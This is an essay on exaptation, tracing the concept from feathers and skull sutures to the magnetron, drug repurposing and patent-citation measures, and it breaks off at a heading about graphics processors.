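# Exaptation of technical components: from gaming graphics processors to deep learning

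## What is exaptation?

Exaptation is the use of an existing feature or part for a purpose that played no role in shaping it. The usual example is the feather. According to a common account, feathers first spread among the ancestors of birds because they kept the animals warm, and flight came much later. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word in 1982 for use in evolutionary biology, and historians of technology have since applied it to tools and machines.

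Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, traced the feather through a series of uses. *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest bird then known, was thoroughly covered in feathers, but its skeleton suggests that it could manage only the simplest flight. Feathers were therefore probably first favoured for some other use, and insulation was the leading candidate. Feathered animals then began to catch insects with their forelimbs. Natural selection (the process by which inherited variants that help their bearers to survive and breed become more common) enlarged the feathers along the arm, because a broader hand caught more insects. These large feathers happened to suit flight, and once the animals took to the air, selection reworked the feathers, the skeleton and the nervous control of the muscles for flying. The black heron of Africa also uses its wings to fish. It stands in shallow water and spreads them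 forward into a canopy, and in the shade it can see fish. The posture seems to be inherited and specific to fishing, but the wings look no different from those of related herons that do not hunt this way.

Gould and Vrba offered this history as a plausible set of events on which to try out their terms, without claiming it was true. They said that finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would support it. *How the Adaptation Got its Start* (Thanukos, 2009) reports that palaeontologists have since found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. These fossils make it hard to argue that feathers first evolved for flight, but they are much weaker evidence of what feathers did first. Thanukos gives insulation as the likely original use, "or something else", and lists sheltering eggs, courtship display and grip on steep slopes among the possible later ones. The insect-catching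 stage in particular is best taken as an illustration.

### Two meanings of "adaptation"

The term "exaptation" seemed necessary because biologists were using "adaptation" in two senses. George Williams, writing in 1966, called a feature an adaptation only if natural selection had shaped it for the function it now serves. Walter Bock counted any feature that currently helps its bearer survive and reproduce, whatever its history. The two definitions often pick out the same features. When they don't, a biologist who has shown that a feature is useful can mistakenly assume that its usefulness explains how it arose.

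Gould and Vrba kept "adaptation" for Williams's sense. They proposed "aptation" for Bock's sense and "exaptation" for the useful features that Williams's definition leaves out. These features come from two sources, so the scheme has three rows.

| How the feature arose | Name of the feature | Name of its use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection built it for its present use | Adaptation | Function | The heron's shading posture, for fishing |
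| Selection built it for a different use | Exaptation | Effect | The basic design of the feather, for flight |
| Selection did not directly build it | Exaptation | Effect | The open seams in a young mammal's skull, for birth |

A feature's current usefulness doesn't show that selection built it for that use, so the vocabulary of exaptation separates functions from effects. A function is the job for which selection built a feature. An effect is something useful that the feature does but that selection didn't build it to do. Calling flight the function of the basic feather design is therefore a claim about the history of feathers, and on the insulation account the claim is false.

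Gould and Vrba used "exaptation" for the feature itself and "cooptation" for the process by which it acquires a new use. Later writers have used the term more loosely. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Adaptation, Perfection, Function*, also apply "exaptation" to the process, and define an exaptation as an adaptation for one purpose that now serves another. That definition excludes the skull seams, which belong to the class of features Gould and Vrba most wanted to name.

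Sutures are the gaps between the unfused bones of a young skull, and they help a mammal's head through the birth canal. Other naturalists had admired them as a beautiful adaptation for birth, and Darwin agreed in 1859 that they help and may even be indispensable. But young birds and reptiles also have sutures, and they only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin inferred that sutures arose from "the laws of growth" and that mammals took advantage of them afterwards. His method of looking for the feature in relatives that don't need it for the same use works well for ruling out an origin, but less well for finding the actual one. "Laws of growth" explains little, and a century and a half later Thanukos could say only that the unfused bones were probably a by-product of other changes to the skeleton.

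### The trouble with "preadaptation"

Biologists before 1982 used the term "preadaptation" for a feature like feathers on an animal that could not fly. The idea answered an objection that St George Mivart, a critic of Darwin, raised in 1871. He asked how a useful structure could have helped its owner in its early stages. Five per cent of a wing, for example, is not enough for flight. The Darwinian answer is that the early stages had a different use, such as keeping the animal warm.

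Gould and Vrba accepted this explanation but disliked the term "preadaptation". Its prefix suggests foresight, as if evolution had produced feathers because birds would later need them, and textbook writers who used the term had to explain immediately that they didn't mean this. The term also makes no sense under their definition of an adaptation as a feature that selection built for its current use. By that definition, feathers that keep a dinosaur warm cannot be any kind of adaptation to flying. They proposed "preaptation" for a feature with a possible second use that nobody has yet seen realised.

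Their larger complaint was that preadaptation covered only features that selection had built for one use and that later served another. It left out features that selection had not built for any use. Repeated DNA was their most striking example. Genomes contain many copies of some sequences, and a spare copy of a gene can change and take on a new function while the original keeps working. Some biologists had argued that the copies exist because evolution needs such flexibility. Gould and Vrba replied that a future benefit cannot cause a present feature, so the copies must have some other source. One proposal was that certain stretches of DNA duplicate themselves and accumulate as long as they do the organism little harm, and that a few of the copies become useful only later.

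From this they concluded that "all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects". Here "randomly" means that a feature's later use is not among the causes of its origin, though those causes may be orderly.

### Does the word add anything?

The main objection to the term is that nearly every part of a living body began as something else. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Mayer, 2015) makes this case using penguins, whose wings a video had described as an exaptation. The bones of a penguin's flipper have become solid, flattened and knife-edged, and each change is an adaptation that improves diving, so the flipper is more than a reused wing. The wing itself evolved from the front leg of a dinosaur. Mayer argued that if descent from an earlier structure is enough to make something an exaptation, then every adaptation is one and the term is "vacuous".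 He preferred "sequential adaptation", and considered even "preadaptation" usable once freed of its old associations.

Larson, Stephens and colleagues reached the same view in *Exapting Exaptation* (2013), citing a practical difficulty. Most traits are under several selective pressures at once and the balance among them keeps shifting, so there may be no moment when a new use replaced an old one. They also counted articles in evolutionary biology and found that mentions of exaptation declined relative to mentions of adaptation between 1997 and 2012. The trend was loose (a straight line accounts for about a third of the variation). Other biologists, in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* (2012), treated exaptation as part of ordinary textbook biology.

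Sterelny and Griffiths asked why the first selective pressure on a trait should have a special status. An explanation of why feathers are so common has to mention flight as well as warmth, since their usefulness in flight has helped to keep them in existence. On this view, a trait is an adaptation for every past use that helps to explain why it still exists. This seems right for feathers. Sterelny and Griffiths still distinguish a trait's current use from its history. Reading is extremely useful, but the mental capacities behind it have not changed in the few thousand years since literacy began to spread, so they call such an ability adaptive without being an adaptation. Their distinction separates uses that selection has acted on from uses that it has not, regardless of which use came first.

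Much of the dispute goes away once the use is stated. In *Exaptation Revisited*, Lloyd and Gould (2017) point out that a trait is an exaptation only *for* something. Feathers, in their example, could have been an adaptation for warmth and at the same time an exaptation for early flight. The question "Is the feather an exaptation?" therefore can't be answered until it names a use, as in "Was the basic design of the feather an exaptation for flight?", to which the answer could have been no.

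The same analysis applies to the penguin. Its flattened bones are adaptations for swimming, while the wing that its first diving ancestors already had was an exaptation for it. Gould and Vrba made the same point about feathers in 1982, writing that a coopted structure will rarely be perfect for its new role and that selection will then add "secondary adaptations". Mayer therefore describes much the same history as they do, but denies that the change of role needs its own name. His alternative, "sequential adaptation", describes the series from leg to wing to flipper but fits some other cases badly. If Darwin was right about skull sutures, there was no earlier adaptation for the series to start from.

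Fitch (2017), in *Exaptation*, proposed a narrower definition as a compromise. He thought Gould and Vrba had overreached by applying the term to any trait that had ever changed its use, which would relabel most adaptations. He would reserve it for the phase when an old organ has just begun to do new work and can barely do it. Selection then refines the organ, perhaps within a few thousand generations, and it becomes an ordinary adaptation again. The kea, a New Zealand parrot that cuts into live sheep with a beak shaped by foraging in soil and logs, appears to be in that phase. Mayer doubted that selection had yet altered the bird for eating sheep. Fitch's definition gives researchers a sequence to look for, in which a new use comes first and redesign follows.

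The remaining argument for the word "exaptation" is that it separates how a feature arose from what it does now, since evidence about one does not settle the other. Gould and Vrba used the spotted hyena to show how easily experts forget this. Female spotted hyenas have an enlarged clitoris and fused labia that closely resemble a male's organs, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals in a greeting ceremony. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, wrote in 1972 that he could think of no other purpose for the female's anatomy and inferred that it had evolved for the ceremony. Gould and Vrba suggested that it might instead be a by-product of high levels of androgens, the hormones that masculinise a developing body, because female spotted hyenas are larger than the males and dominate them. Two researchers had measured androgen levels in 1979 and found no difference between the sexes in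 spotted hyenas. In two related species, whose females neither dominate the males nor have the unusual anatomy, females had much lower levels than males.

That result links the anatomy to the hormones but doesn't show which of them selection favoured. Gould and Vrba admitted that the causation could be reversed, with selection for the greeting organs raising the hormone levels and dominance following as a side effect. They complained that hardly anyone had thought to check, despite years of speculation about the animal.

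Fossils sometimes show more clearly whether a trait first evolved for its current use. Hollow bones help birds fly, but Thanukos notes that birds' dinosaur relatives also had air spaces in their bones. One of them, *Sauroposeidon*, weighed about 50 tons, which suggests that hollow bones did not first evolve for flight.

Biologists still disagree about whether adaptive or non-adaptive explanations carry the burden of proof. According to *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett's Criticism* (Pievani and Sanguettoli, 2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that researchers may accept a non-adaptive origin only after testing all the adaptive ones. The paper also quotes Fitch for the opposite view, that researchers should claim adaptation only as a last resort. Neither default looks safe. A by-product explanation has to show how the body's development links the by-product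 to the trait that selection favoured, and the hyena researchers had only half of such a link. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) observes that establishing this link can demand more evidence than an adaptive explanation does.

### Graphics processors and neural networks

A graphics processor (GPU) is a chip that does the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Engineers first built it to compute images, mainly for video games. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training repeatedly adjusts those weights to reduce the network's errors on data. People now train neural networks on GPUs, which makes the GPU the best-known candidate for exaptation in computing. People use cases like this to support two general claims, neither of which follows from the biology alone. The first is that nobody can list in advance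 all the uses a part may come to have. The second is that repurposing, meaning any new use of an existing thing, planned or not, makes jumps in the capability of AI systems hard to foresee.

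## Can things that people design be exapted?

Feathers and skull sutures had no designer, whereas engineers designed every part of a graphics processor for some purpose, so applying the term "exaptation" to technology requires some argument. Economists and management researchers began to make that argument in the late 1990s, largely to explain how new industries appear.

Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, asked why markets seem to change suddenly when technologies, seen close up, improve in small steps. He argued that the decisive event is the application of an existing technology to a new kind of use, which he called "speciation" by analogy with the origin of species. The technology may hardly change at that moment, but it then develops in its own direction because buyers in the new market want different things and may have more money to spend. His example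 was wireless communication, which began as telegraphy and later branched into broadcasting and telephony. Westinghouse, an American electrical manufacturer, needed only a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to develop a broadcast radio set for the mass market. Adner and Levinthal (2002), in *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies*, described the internet in the same way.

In *The Economic Implications of Exaptation*, Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman (2002) applied Gould and Vrba's vocabulary to such cases. They expected most technologies to follow a sequence: engineers develop something for one use, an entrepreneur takes it into another, and further engineering fits it to the new market. They explained this move mostly by cost. Knowledge is expensive to produce but cheap to reuse, and few firms will fund much research for a market that does not exist yet. A new market therefore tends to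 start with technology whose development was already paid for in another market.

A component can also take on a new use within the same machine. Engines powerful enough for the first tractors were so heavy that they buckled the chassis. Then somebody proposed leaving out the chassis and attaching the front axle and driver's seat to the engine, gearbox and drive axle, since these were already huge and rigid. Manufacturers still build tractors this way.

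Pierpaolo Andriani and Giuseppe Carignani generalised such examples in 2014 under the name "modular exaptation". A module is a part that does a fairly self-contained job within a larger system. Carignani (2018), in *An Evolutionary Perspective of Radical Innovation*, uses the term when people design and make a module for one function and later reproduce it for another. Looking at parts helps because they usually have a history even when the product as a whole is radically new. The valves of the modern trumpet, for example, came from blast furnaces, where they controlled the flow of air. Friedrich Blühmel, a horn player who worked for a mining company, made the connection.

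Knowledge, as well as physical parts, can move to a new use. Gino Cattani traced the American glassmaker Corning's success in optical fibre (thin strands of glass that carry signals as light) to knowledge the firm had built up before a fibre industry existed. He called this "technological pre-adaptation". Dew (2007), in *Pre-adaptation, exaptation and technology speciation*, admired the history but objected to the term because nobody could have known, while Corning was doing the research, which of it would turn out to be useful. Gould and Vrba had objected to the term for much the same reason.

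A furnace at the company is a more concrete example. According to Optics & Photonics News' *The Breakthrough Birth of Low-Loss Fiber Optics*, the chemist Frank Zimar had built it for a semiconductor project, and no other furnace at the research centre could soften fused silica. Zimar and his colleague Robert Maurer used it to draw their first single-mode fibre. Maurer remembered the result as terrible, but it showed that fused silica could be drawn into fibre.

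### From radar set to microwave oven

Papers on exaptation often use the microwave oven as an example. The oven is built around the magnetron, a vacuum tube that turns electrical power into microwaves and that supplied the signal for radar sets in the Second World War. In the familiar story, Percy Spencer, an engineer at the American firm Raytheon, stood near a running magnetron in 1945 and found that the candy bar in his pocket had melted. According to the American Physical Society (APS), he then put popcorn kernels near the tube, and they popped. Next he cut a hole in a kettle, put an egg inside and directed microwaves through the hole, and the egg exploded in a colleague's face. Raytheon filed for a patent that October.

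The candy bar story may be a legend, and the discovery was probably slower and smaller than it suggests. John Osepchuk, a Raytheon researcher quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *A Brief History of the Microwave Oven*, reported that Spencer's subordinates all remembered a gradual process. Many people had noticed warmth near the tubes or experimented with popcorn, and Spencer's key contribution was that he could get the company to act. Heating with radio waves wasn't new either. Osepchuk's *A History of Microwave Heating Applications* (1984) places microwave heating after similar work at lower radio frequencies.

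Turning a radar tube that could pop corn into a kitchen appliance took further design work. Spencer realised that a rectangular metal box would make a good cooking chamber, because microwaves resonate inside it. Raytheon also modified the magnetron (Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, 2017, *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*). The resulting oven, the Radarange, came out in 1946 or 1947 (accounts differ). It stood over five feet tall and weighed more than 750 pounds, according to EBSCO's *Microwave ovens invented*.

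The Radarange sold slowly at first. It cost about $5,000, and Raytheon marketed it to commercial kitchens. Davis (2016), in *A History of the Microwave Oven*, notes that a 1955 model still sold only in limited numbers to restaurants and that commercial success took two decades. The APS blames public fear of microwaves as well as price and size. Dew and Sarasvathy (2016), in *Exaptation and niche construction*, point out more generally that a new technology may not create its own market, so entrepreneurs have to build one. One could therefore date the magnetron's change of use to the popcorn, the first oven or the first oven that sold well, a span of some twenty years.

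### The problem of intention

Biologists can define function by history because natural selection has no aims. Artefacts have designers, so it seems natural to define an artefact's function as what its designer meant it to do. Some philosophers conclude that the biological notion does not fit technology. Carignani discusses two of them, Vermaas and Houkes, who used the example of the Britannia Bridge in Wales. Its trains ran through a hollow iron tube, a type of structure that came from shipbuilding. Yet the bridge's function was surely to carry trains, not to keep a ship afloat.

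Carignani replies that the tube has a history even if the bridge does not. Shipbuilders had used box girders like it to resist bending and twisting, and William Fairbairn, an experienced naval engineer, worked on the bridge. The historical notion of function can then still apply to parts. But if the girder resisted bending in both ships and the bridge, its function never changed, and the case looks more like a simple transfer than an exaptation.

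Much of the difficulty goes away once one asks whose intention matters. Spencer meant to pop the corn, but the engineers who had developed the magnetron had no such purpose, and only their aims help explain why the tube existed. Dew and colleagues accept that exapting a technology normally takes a deliberate act, which is compatible with Gould and Vrba's principle that a feature's later use plays no part in its origin. In technology, unlike in biology, a designer can foresee a later use and build for it. The later use is then one of the causes of the part, and the principle fails.

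Andriani and colleagues prefer to leave intention out, since it is notoriously hard to measure. In Gould and Vrba's scheme a coopted feature has to raise the fitness of its bearer, and Andriani and colleagues take market demand as the economic counterpart of fitness. They work through five versions of a cake pan that becomes a flying disc:

| What happens | Exaptation, judged by demand? |
|---|---|
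| A designer imagines using a cake pan as a flying toy | No |
| Children throw cake pans at each other | Uncertain |
| Somebody sells unaltered cake pans as flying discs | Yes |
| A designer reshapes the pan into a frisbee but never sells it | No |
| A firm sells the frisbee and creates a new niche in the toy market | Yes |

The children are a hard case because they might be throwing the pans as they would throw snowballs, with no interest in how a pan flies.

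Andriani and colleagues chose demand as their criterion for a study that had to count new uses of medicines, since demand leaves records that researchers can count. As a definition, it has the odd consequence that only sales distinguish a frisbee in the shop from one on the inventor's shelf, though they are the same object with the same origin. The method also still depends partly on intention, because it requires a complete list of the functions for which a product first entered its market, and that list largely records what the product's makers meant it to do.

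Larson and colleagues, by contrast, made intention the defining feature of exaptation. They think the term has been more successful in the history of technology than in biology because people act with foresight, which makes it easier to tell an old use from a new one. They would reserve "exaptation" for unambiguous, intentional changes of function and call everything that blind selection produces an adaptation. The steel drums that Trinidadian carnival performers made from 55-gallon oil containers qualify, as do the discarded horseshoes that French farmers turned into gate closures. Feathers do not qualify, and neither do defunct bits of grammar that stay in a language for generations and then acquire a new role without anyone intending it.

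This definition sensibly places intention at the moment of reuse, but it excludes the cases for which Gould and Vrba coined the word. It also doesn't account for the original designer's foresight. Suppose a company designs a chip for two markets, sells it in one and later moves it to the other. This would count as exaptation because the company reassigned the chip on purpose, even though it had designed the chip for both uses.

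### A three-part test

A workable test for designed things can take something from each side, although none of these authors states it in quite this form. A part is an exaptation for a new use if it meets three conditions:

1. People shaped the part for an earlier use.
2. The new use was not one of their design aims.
3. The part served the new use before anyone redesigned it for that use.

The test requires an earlier use, so it is narrower than Gould and Vrba's definition, which also includes by-products. Dew and colleagues would include the unwanted refinery by-products that manufacturers turned into plastics after the Second World War, but the test excludes them because nobody had designed them for any purpose. The question about design aims addresses foresight, and the requirement that use come before redesign follows the sequence Fitch proposed for biology. Sales are not part of the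 test because they indicate how much an exaptation mattered, not whether it happened.

By this test, a cake pan becomes an exaptation for flying once somebody throws one and it flies well enough to be worth throwing again. Imagining the throw is not enough. The frisbee is an adaptation whether or not anyone buys it, because its designer shaped it to fly.

The magnetron also qualifies as an exaptation. Engineers developed it for radar, not cooking, and it heated food before Raytheon modified it to do so. Osepchuk's less romantic account supports the same conclusion, since his colleagues also remembered the warmth and the popcorn. The modified tube and the metal box are what Gould and Vrba would call secondary adaptations.

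Other cases meet the conditions only partly. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 to record dictation, and Dew and colleagues treat the jukebox, its first major use, as an exaptation that nobody could have predicted. But Edison had published a list of ten possible uses in 1878, with reproducing music fourth. The list lacked only the idea of a coin-operated machine for public places. He kept selling phonographs to offices for ten years and resisted the jukebox as a trivial use of a serious invention. He thus foresaw music as a use but did not design the phonograph for it.

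The answer can also depend on how the use is described. Carignani points out that a magnetron converts electricity into microwaves in both a radar set and an oven, so its function, described that way, never changed. He prefers to describe function by what people selected the object for, which makes radar and cooking different functions. Andriani and Kaminska (2020), in *Exploring the dynamics of novelty production through exaptation*, keep both descriptions. They use "functionality" for a device's general effect and "function" for the purpose for which people use that effect. In their example, GPS first guided bombs and later cars, so it gained a new function while its functionality, finding a location, stayed the same. Using GPS to detect volcanic ash, which alters its signals, adds both a new function and a new functionality.

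The distinction affects how well a firm can foresee new uses. A firm can search deliberately for new markets where a known effect would be useful, for instance by analogy with existing ones, but it can't search in this way for a use that depends on an effect nobody has noticed.

Finally, parts differ in how well they serve a new use before they are redesigned. Westinghouse had a radio set for the mass market within weeks. Zimar's furnace drew a poor fibre, and Raytheon's tube needed modification and a new cabinet before a restaurant could use it. Anyone counting exaptations has to decide how badly a part can perform at first and still qualify, and how vague an earlier idea of the new use must be not to count as a design aim.

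## How common is exaptation when researchers measure it?

Medicine has many well-known exaptations. Doctors gave Marsilid to patients with tuberculosis, noticed that it made them euphoric, and so found the first antidepressant. AZT began in 1964 as a cancer drug and became the first drug against HIV. The first cancer chemotherapy that American regulators approved came from mustard gas. A list like this can't show how common such changes are, because it leaves out the drugs that never gained a second use. To measure a rate, researchers have to choose a sample without regard to outcomes, then judge every later use by the same rule.

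Andriani and colleagues measured exaptation in medicines, and they think they were the first to measure it in any industry. Drugs are suitable because their uses are unusually well documented. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for particular uses, which gives a clear starting point. Doctors may then prescribe it for other conditions, and this off-label use accounts for about a fifth of American prescriptions. A commercial database, DrugDex, lists both approved and off-label uses.

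### Later uses of 83 drugs

Andriani and colleagues studied 83 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1998 and 2000. The drugs came onto the market with 151 uses in total, and by 2013 they had gained 430 more. The researchers judged 179 of these later uses, or 42%, to be exaptive.

They first measured how far each later use lay from the original one in a standard classification of diseases, which has 17 broad classes divided into subclasses. They called the distance large if the two uses fell in different classes, intermediate if they fell in different subclasses of the same class, and short if they shared a subclass. Large and intermediate distances counted as exaptations. Tolcapone, for example, entered the market as a treatment for Parkinson's disease, which is classified as a disease of the nervous system. Doctors also use it for depression, which is classified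 as a mental disorder, so the distance is large.

But a classification of diseases doesn't describe what drugs do. It may put cancer patients' pain under cancer, so that a painkiller seems to have become a cancer drug. Two coders therefore reviewed each use, reading about the diseases and how each drug acts in the body. The two methods agreed on 162 exaptive uses. Another 62 counted as exaptive by distance alone, and another 20 by the coders' judgment alone. The coders accepted 71% of the large jumps but about 19% of the intermediate ones. Andriani and colleagues based their results on the coders' stricter count. Using distance alone would have given 52%, which is ten percentage points higher.

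The published tables are also slightly inconsistent. The comparison of methods lists 182 exaptive uses instead of 179, and some yearly percentages don't match the counts beside them (for 2000, 46 of 101 uses is listed as 36%). The overall figure of 42% does match its counts.

That figure is a share of later uses, but other researchers sometimes misquote it. Ferreira, Reisz and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution*, cite it as an estimate that about 40% of drugs "have started as something else". The share of drugs that gained at least one exaptive use happens to be similar, at 45%, but most of those drugs also kept their original use.

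### One drug with a quarter of the exaptations

The drugs gained an average of 2.2 exaptive uses each, but hardly any were close to that average. Of the 83 drugs, 46 gained none, and 13 of those had no new uses of any kind. Thalidomide had 45 exaptive uses, a quarter of the total. Without it, the average drops to 1.6, and the 42% drops to about 35% if all of thalidomide's later uses were exaptive.

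Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and left the market in 1962 after causing severe malformations in unborn children. Two years later a doctor named Sheskin gave it to a terminally ill patient to sedate him through an extremely painful complication of leprosy, and the complication cleared up. Doctors later found that the drug also worked against mouth ulcers and wasting in people with AIDS, against graft-versus-host disease (in which transplanted immune cells attack the recipient's body) and against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers have traced these effects to at least seven biochemical pathways, none of which anyone had anticipated.

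Thalidomide is in the sample because the FDA approved it in 1998. But other countries had already approved 18 of the 83 drugs, and for these Andriani and colleagues took the earlier foreign use as the starting point, which for thalidomide was sedation. Thalidomide may lead partly because this gave it 57 years to gain new uses, while a drug first sold between 1998 and 2000 had 13 to 15.

Andriani and colleagues also tested whether the counts fit a power law, a distribution in which a few enormous values are normal, and could not reject it. In some power laws, the average never stabilizes, however many cases are added. A sample of 83 is too small to reliably distinguish a power law from other lopsided distributions, but under any of them the average is a poor guide to the next drug, for which the most likely outcome is no exaptive use.

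### What the makers already knew

Andriani and colleagues checked whether a drug's makers had been aiming at a later use from the start. They searched the medical literature for each use they had provisionally counted, and removed 26 because a paper had linked the drug to that use before the drug went on sale. They also checked the drugs' patent classes for signs that the company had the use in mind, but this made little difference.

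The search removes uses that were public knowledge, but not those a company had considered privately or had planned to test after the first approval. A patent class is too broad to reveal most such plans. Andriani and colleagues point to an earlier study of the 1998 drugs, which found that users, mainly clinicians, had discovered most of the later uses. That makes secret planning a less likely explanation for most of them, although a clinician may also rediscover a use the maker had already considered.

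The check can also exclude genuine exaptations. If developers discover an unexpected use for a drug during clinical trials, a paper about it may well appear before the drug goes on sale. The use is then left out of the count even though nobody designed the drug for it. Similarly, Pfizer developed Viagra to treat high blood pressure but launched it for erectile dysfunction. The change that made the drug famous isn't counted because counting starts at launch.

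### Are exaptations usually breakthroughs?

Andriani and colleagues called a use radical if it gave doctors a new or far better treatment for a disease that they had treated badly or not at all. Only about 20 of the 430 later uses (4.6%) were radical, and about 95% of these were exaptive. But only 10.4% of the exaptive uses were radical, so an unexpected use for a drug is most likely a modest addition to existing treatments. There were so few radical uses that one drug could greatly affect these percentages, and thalidomide accounted for seven of them.

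The link between exaptation and radical uses follows partly from how the two are defined. When a drug's later use is close to its original one, the drug is already a treatment in that field, so the later use is unlikely to be the first good treatment there. None of the radical uses were in the short-distance group, and about 85% were in the large-distance group.

Another reason not to apply the 42% to machines is that doctors can try a drug on a new disease without altering it, so every use in the study meets the requirement that use come before redesign. Engineers often can't try a part in a new use without altering it first.

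### Patents that cite across fields

No database lists everything that people do with an engine or a chip, so researchers who study inventions in general use patents. Each patent cites earlier ones that it builds on, and patent offices sort patents into technical classes. When a patent cites one from a different class, that might indicate a change of function.

Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, applied this idea to 19,076 US patents granted in the first half of 1991. They took the later patents that cited each one by the end of 1999 and calculated the share whose main class was not among the cited patent's classes. If ten later patents cite an invention and four of them have main classes outside its own classes, it scores 0.4. A patent's secondary classes can include applications its inventors foresaw, so excluding those classes is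 meant to leave only unforeseen uses.

Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing use the magnetron as an example. A 1938 magnetron patent belongs to two classes for electric lamps and discharge devices, while Spencer's 1950 patent for cooking with microwaves belongs to a class for food. They call their score "exaptive potential" because a citation from another class doesn't prove that anybody gave the invention a new function. Finding out would take a separate case study of each patent.

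Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing used the score to examine which inventions attract such citations. Inventions whose parts were moderately interdependent attracted the most. Inventors who had already patented in either the old field or the new one were also more likely to make the connection. They had predicted that patents with many legal claims would deter other firms, but these patents drew more citations from distant classes. Perhaps broad claims push competitors to work in more distant fields, or perhaps better inventions have more claims.

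He, Lee and Lee (2024), in *Innovation beyond intention*, worked in the opposite direction. They took 3.4 million US patents from 1980 to 2010 and measured how much each one had borrowed from the patents that it cites, which they call its ancestors. The formula for a patent and one ancestor is:

exaptation value = content similarity × field distance

A patent's exaptation value relative to an ancestor is their content similarity multiplied by their field distance. The value is high only if the technology stays much the same while the field changes. To measure content similarity, a language model turns each patent's abstract into a list of 384 numbers, and the similarity is how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Field distance is one minus the overlap between the two patents' classification codes. If the similarity is 0.7 and the field distance is 0.9, the exaptation value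 is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

| Patent and ancestor | Content similarity | Field distance | Exaptation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Columbia University's method of inserting genes into cells, and its one usable ancestor | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Monsanto soybean, and a DuPont patent | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Monsanto soybean, and the ancestor nearest in field | Over 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
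| Monsanto soybean, and its highest-scoring ancestor | Over 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The last row gives a reason to doubt that these values measure changes of function. The patent covers a soybean variety that tolerates a weedkiller, and its abstract is almost the same as its ancestor's. Yet the pair scores higher than the Columbia patent, which helped to found modern biotechnology, because the soybean patent and its ancestor carry different sets of codes. Google's PageRank patent, by contrast, scores too low. Its method of ranking web pages by their incoming links drew on the theory of social networks, but the formula compares it only with the seven earlier patents it cites. Its highest value is 0.33, below the average patent's 0.37.

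The highest value across all of a patent's ancestors rose between 1980 and 2010 in every broad field, by 28% in computers and communications and by 39% in mechanical technology. He and colleagues take this as a sign that inventors increasingly borrow from other fields. They also tracked the lowest value, which is high only if everything a patent cites comes from other fields. They called patents whose lowest value was above a fixed threshold "exaptation-driven", and the share of these patents fell over the period.

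The number of citations could explain some of both trends. The largest of twenty values tends to be higher than the largest of two, and the smallest tends to be lower. Patents with more ancestors do have higher maxima and lower minima in these data, so if inventors came to cite more patents over the years, the maximum would tend to rise and the minimum to fall even if the way people invent stayed the same.

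He and colleagues also compared exaptation values with disruptiveness. They call a patent disruptive if later patents cite it without citing its ancestors, as though it had made them obsolete. When they averaged the figures within each of 124 patent classes, they found no clear link between the maximum value and disruptiveness. A small positive link appeared once they adjusted for differences such as how varied the cited patents were. They estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in the maximum value goes with a rise in disruptiveness of about 3% of its average, and the same increase in the minimum value with a rise of about 18%. The second figure may partly reflect the number of ancestors, because patents with few ancestors tend to have high minima and to count as disruptive, and the regressions don't adjust for that number.

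### Physics papers and IKEA furniture

Ferreira and colleagues looked for exaptation among more than 450,000 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They sorted the papers into subfields according to who cites whom and measured how evenly each paper's citations were spread across them. The spread is −Σ *p* log *p* ÷ log *N*, where *p* is the fraction of citations from each of the *N* subfields. It is 0 when all the citations come from one subfield and 1 when they are divided equally. An exapted paper's spread should start near 0, rise as a second subfield begins to cite it, and fall again as that subfield comes to supply most of the citations.

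A 1947 paper by P. R. Wallace on the electrons in graphite fits this pattern. Graphite consists of stacked layers of carbon atoms, and Wallace calculated the behaviour of a single layer as a first step towards the whole. Physicists now call that layer graphene and know that it can exist by itself, which nobody thought possible at the time. Papers in the graphene subfield have cited Wallace 613 times, while papers in the subfield he was writing for have cited him 33 times. His calculation plainly reached readers he hadn't imagined, though it arguably still does its original job of describing electrons in a layer of carbon.

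Ferreira and colleagues found ten more papers with a similar pattern, mostly by searching the 200 most-cited ones. This doesn't give a rate, because papers that a second field picked up are more likely to be among the most cited.

Household products show changes of function more directly. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses (2022)* examines 3,029 "hacks", home-made modifications of IKEA products posted on a fan website between 2006 and 2019. At least three online workers compared each hack with the original product and judged whether its intended use had changed. By majority vote, it had changed in half of the cases. For example, one person shortened a stool for a child, which didn't change its use, while others turned the same model into a swing, a clothes rack and a bicycle.

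Pairs of workers agreed 70% of the time, which is only moderately good, since random guesses on a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time. The definition is also looser than the three-part test, because it includes the bicycle even though its maker redesigned the stool before putting it to its new use.

The study mainly compares hacks that began with a problem to solve and hacks that began with a product to use. The product's function changed in 55% of the first group and 42% of the second. One explanation is "functional fixedness", which means that people who start with a stool keep seeing it as something to sit on. Another is that people have unusual problems for which no closely related product exists, so they must use one made for another purpose. The gap was 14 percentage points for first-time hackers but almost zero for those with one earlier hack. It was also smaller for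 modular furniture, which can be taken apart and reassembled in other ways.

These percentages are based on hacks that worked well enough for somebody to photograph and post, so they can't show how often an attempt to find a new use succeeds. The drug study can't show this either, because it left out the later uses that DrugDex rated ineffective.

All of these counts also miss potential uses that nobody has tried. Biologists can study some of these by simulation, as Barve and Wagner did in 2013 for metabolic networks, the sets of chemical reactions that let a cell live on its food. Ferreira and colleagues cite this work as an example of exaptation, because a network that lets a cell live on one food source may already let it live on others. A simulation can test such a network on one food after another, but nobody has a comparable list of jobs to try on a machine part.

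### Would these measures have caught the graphics processor?

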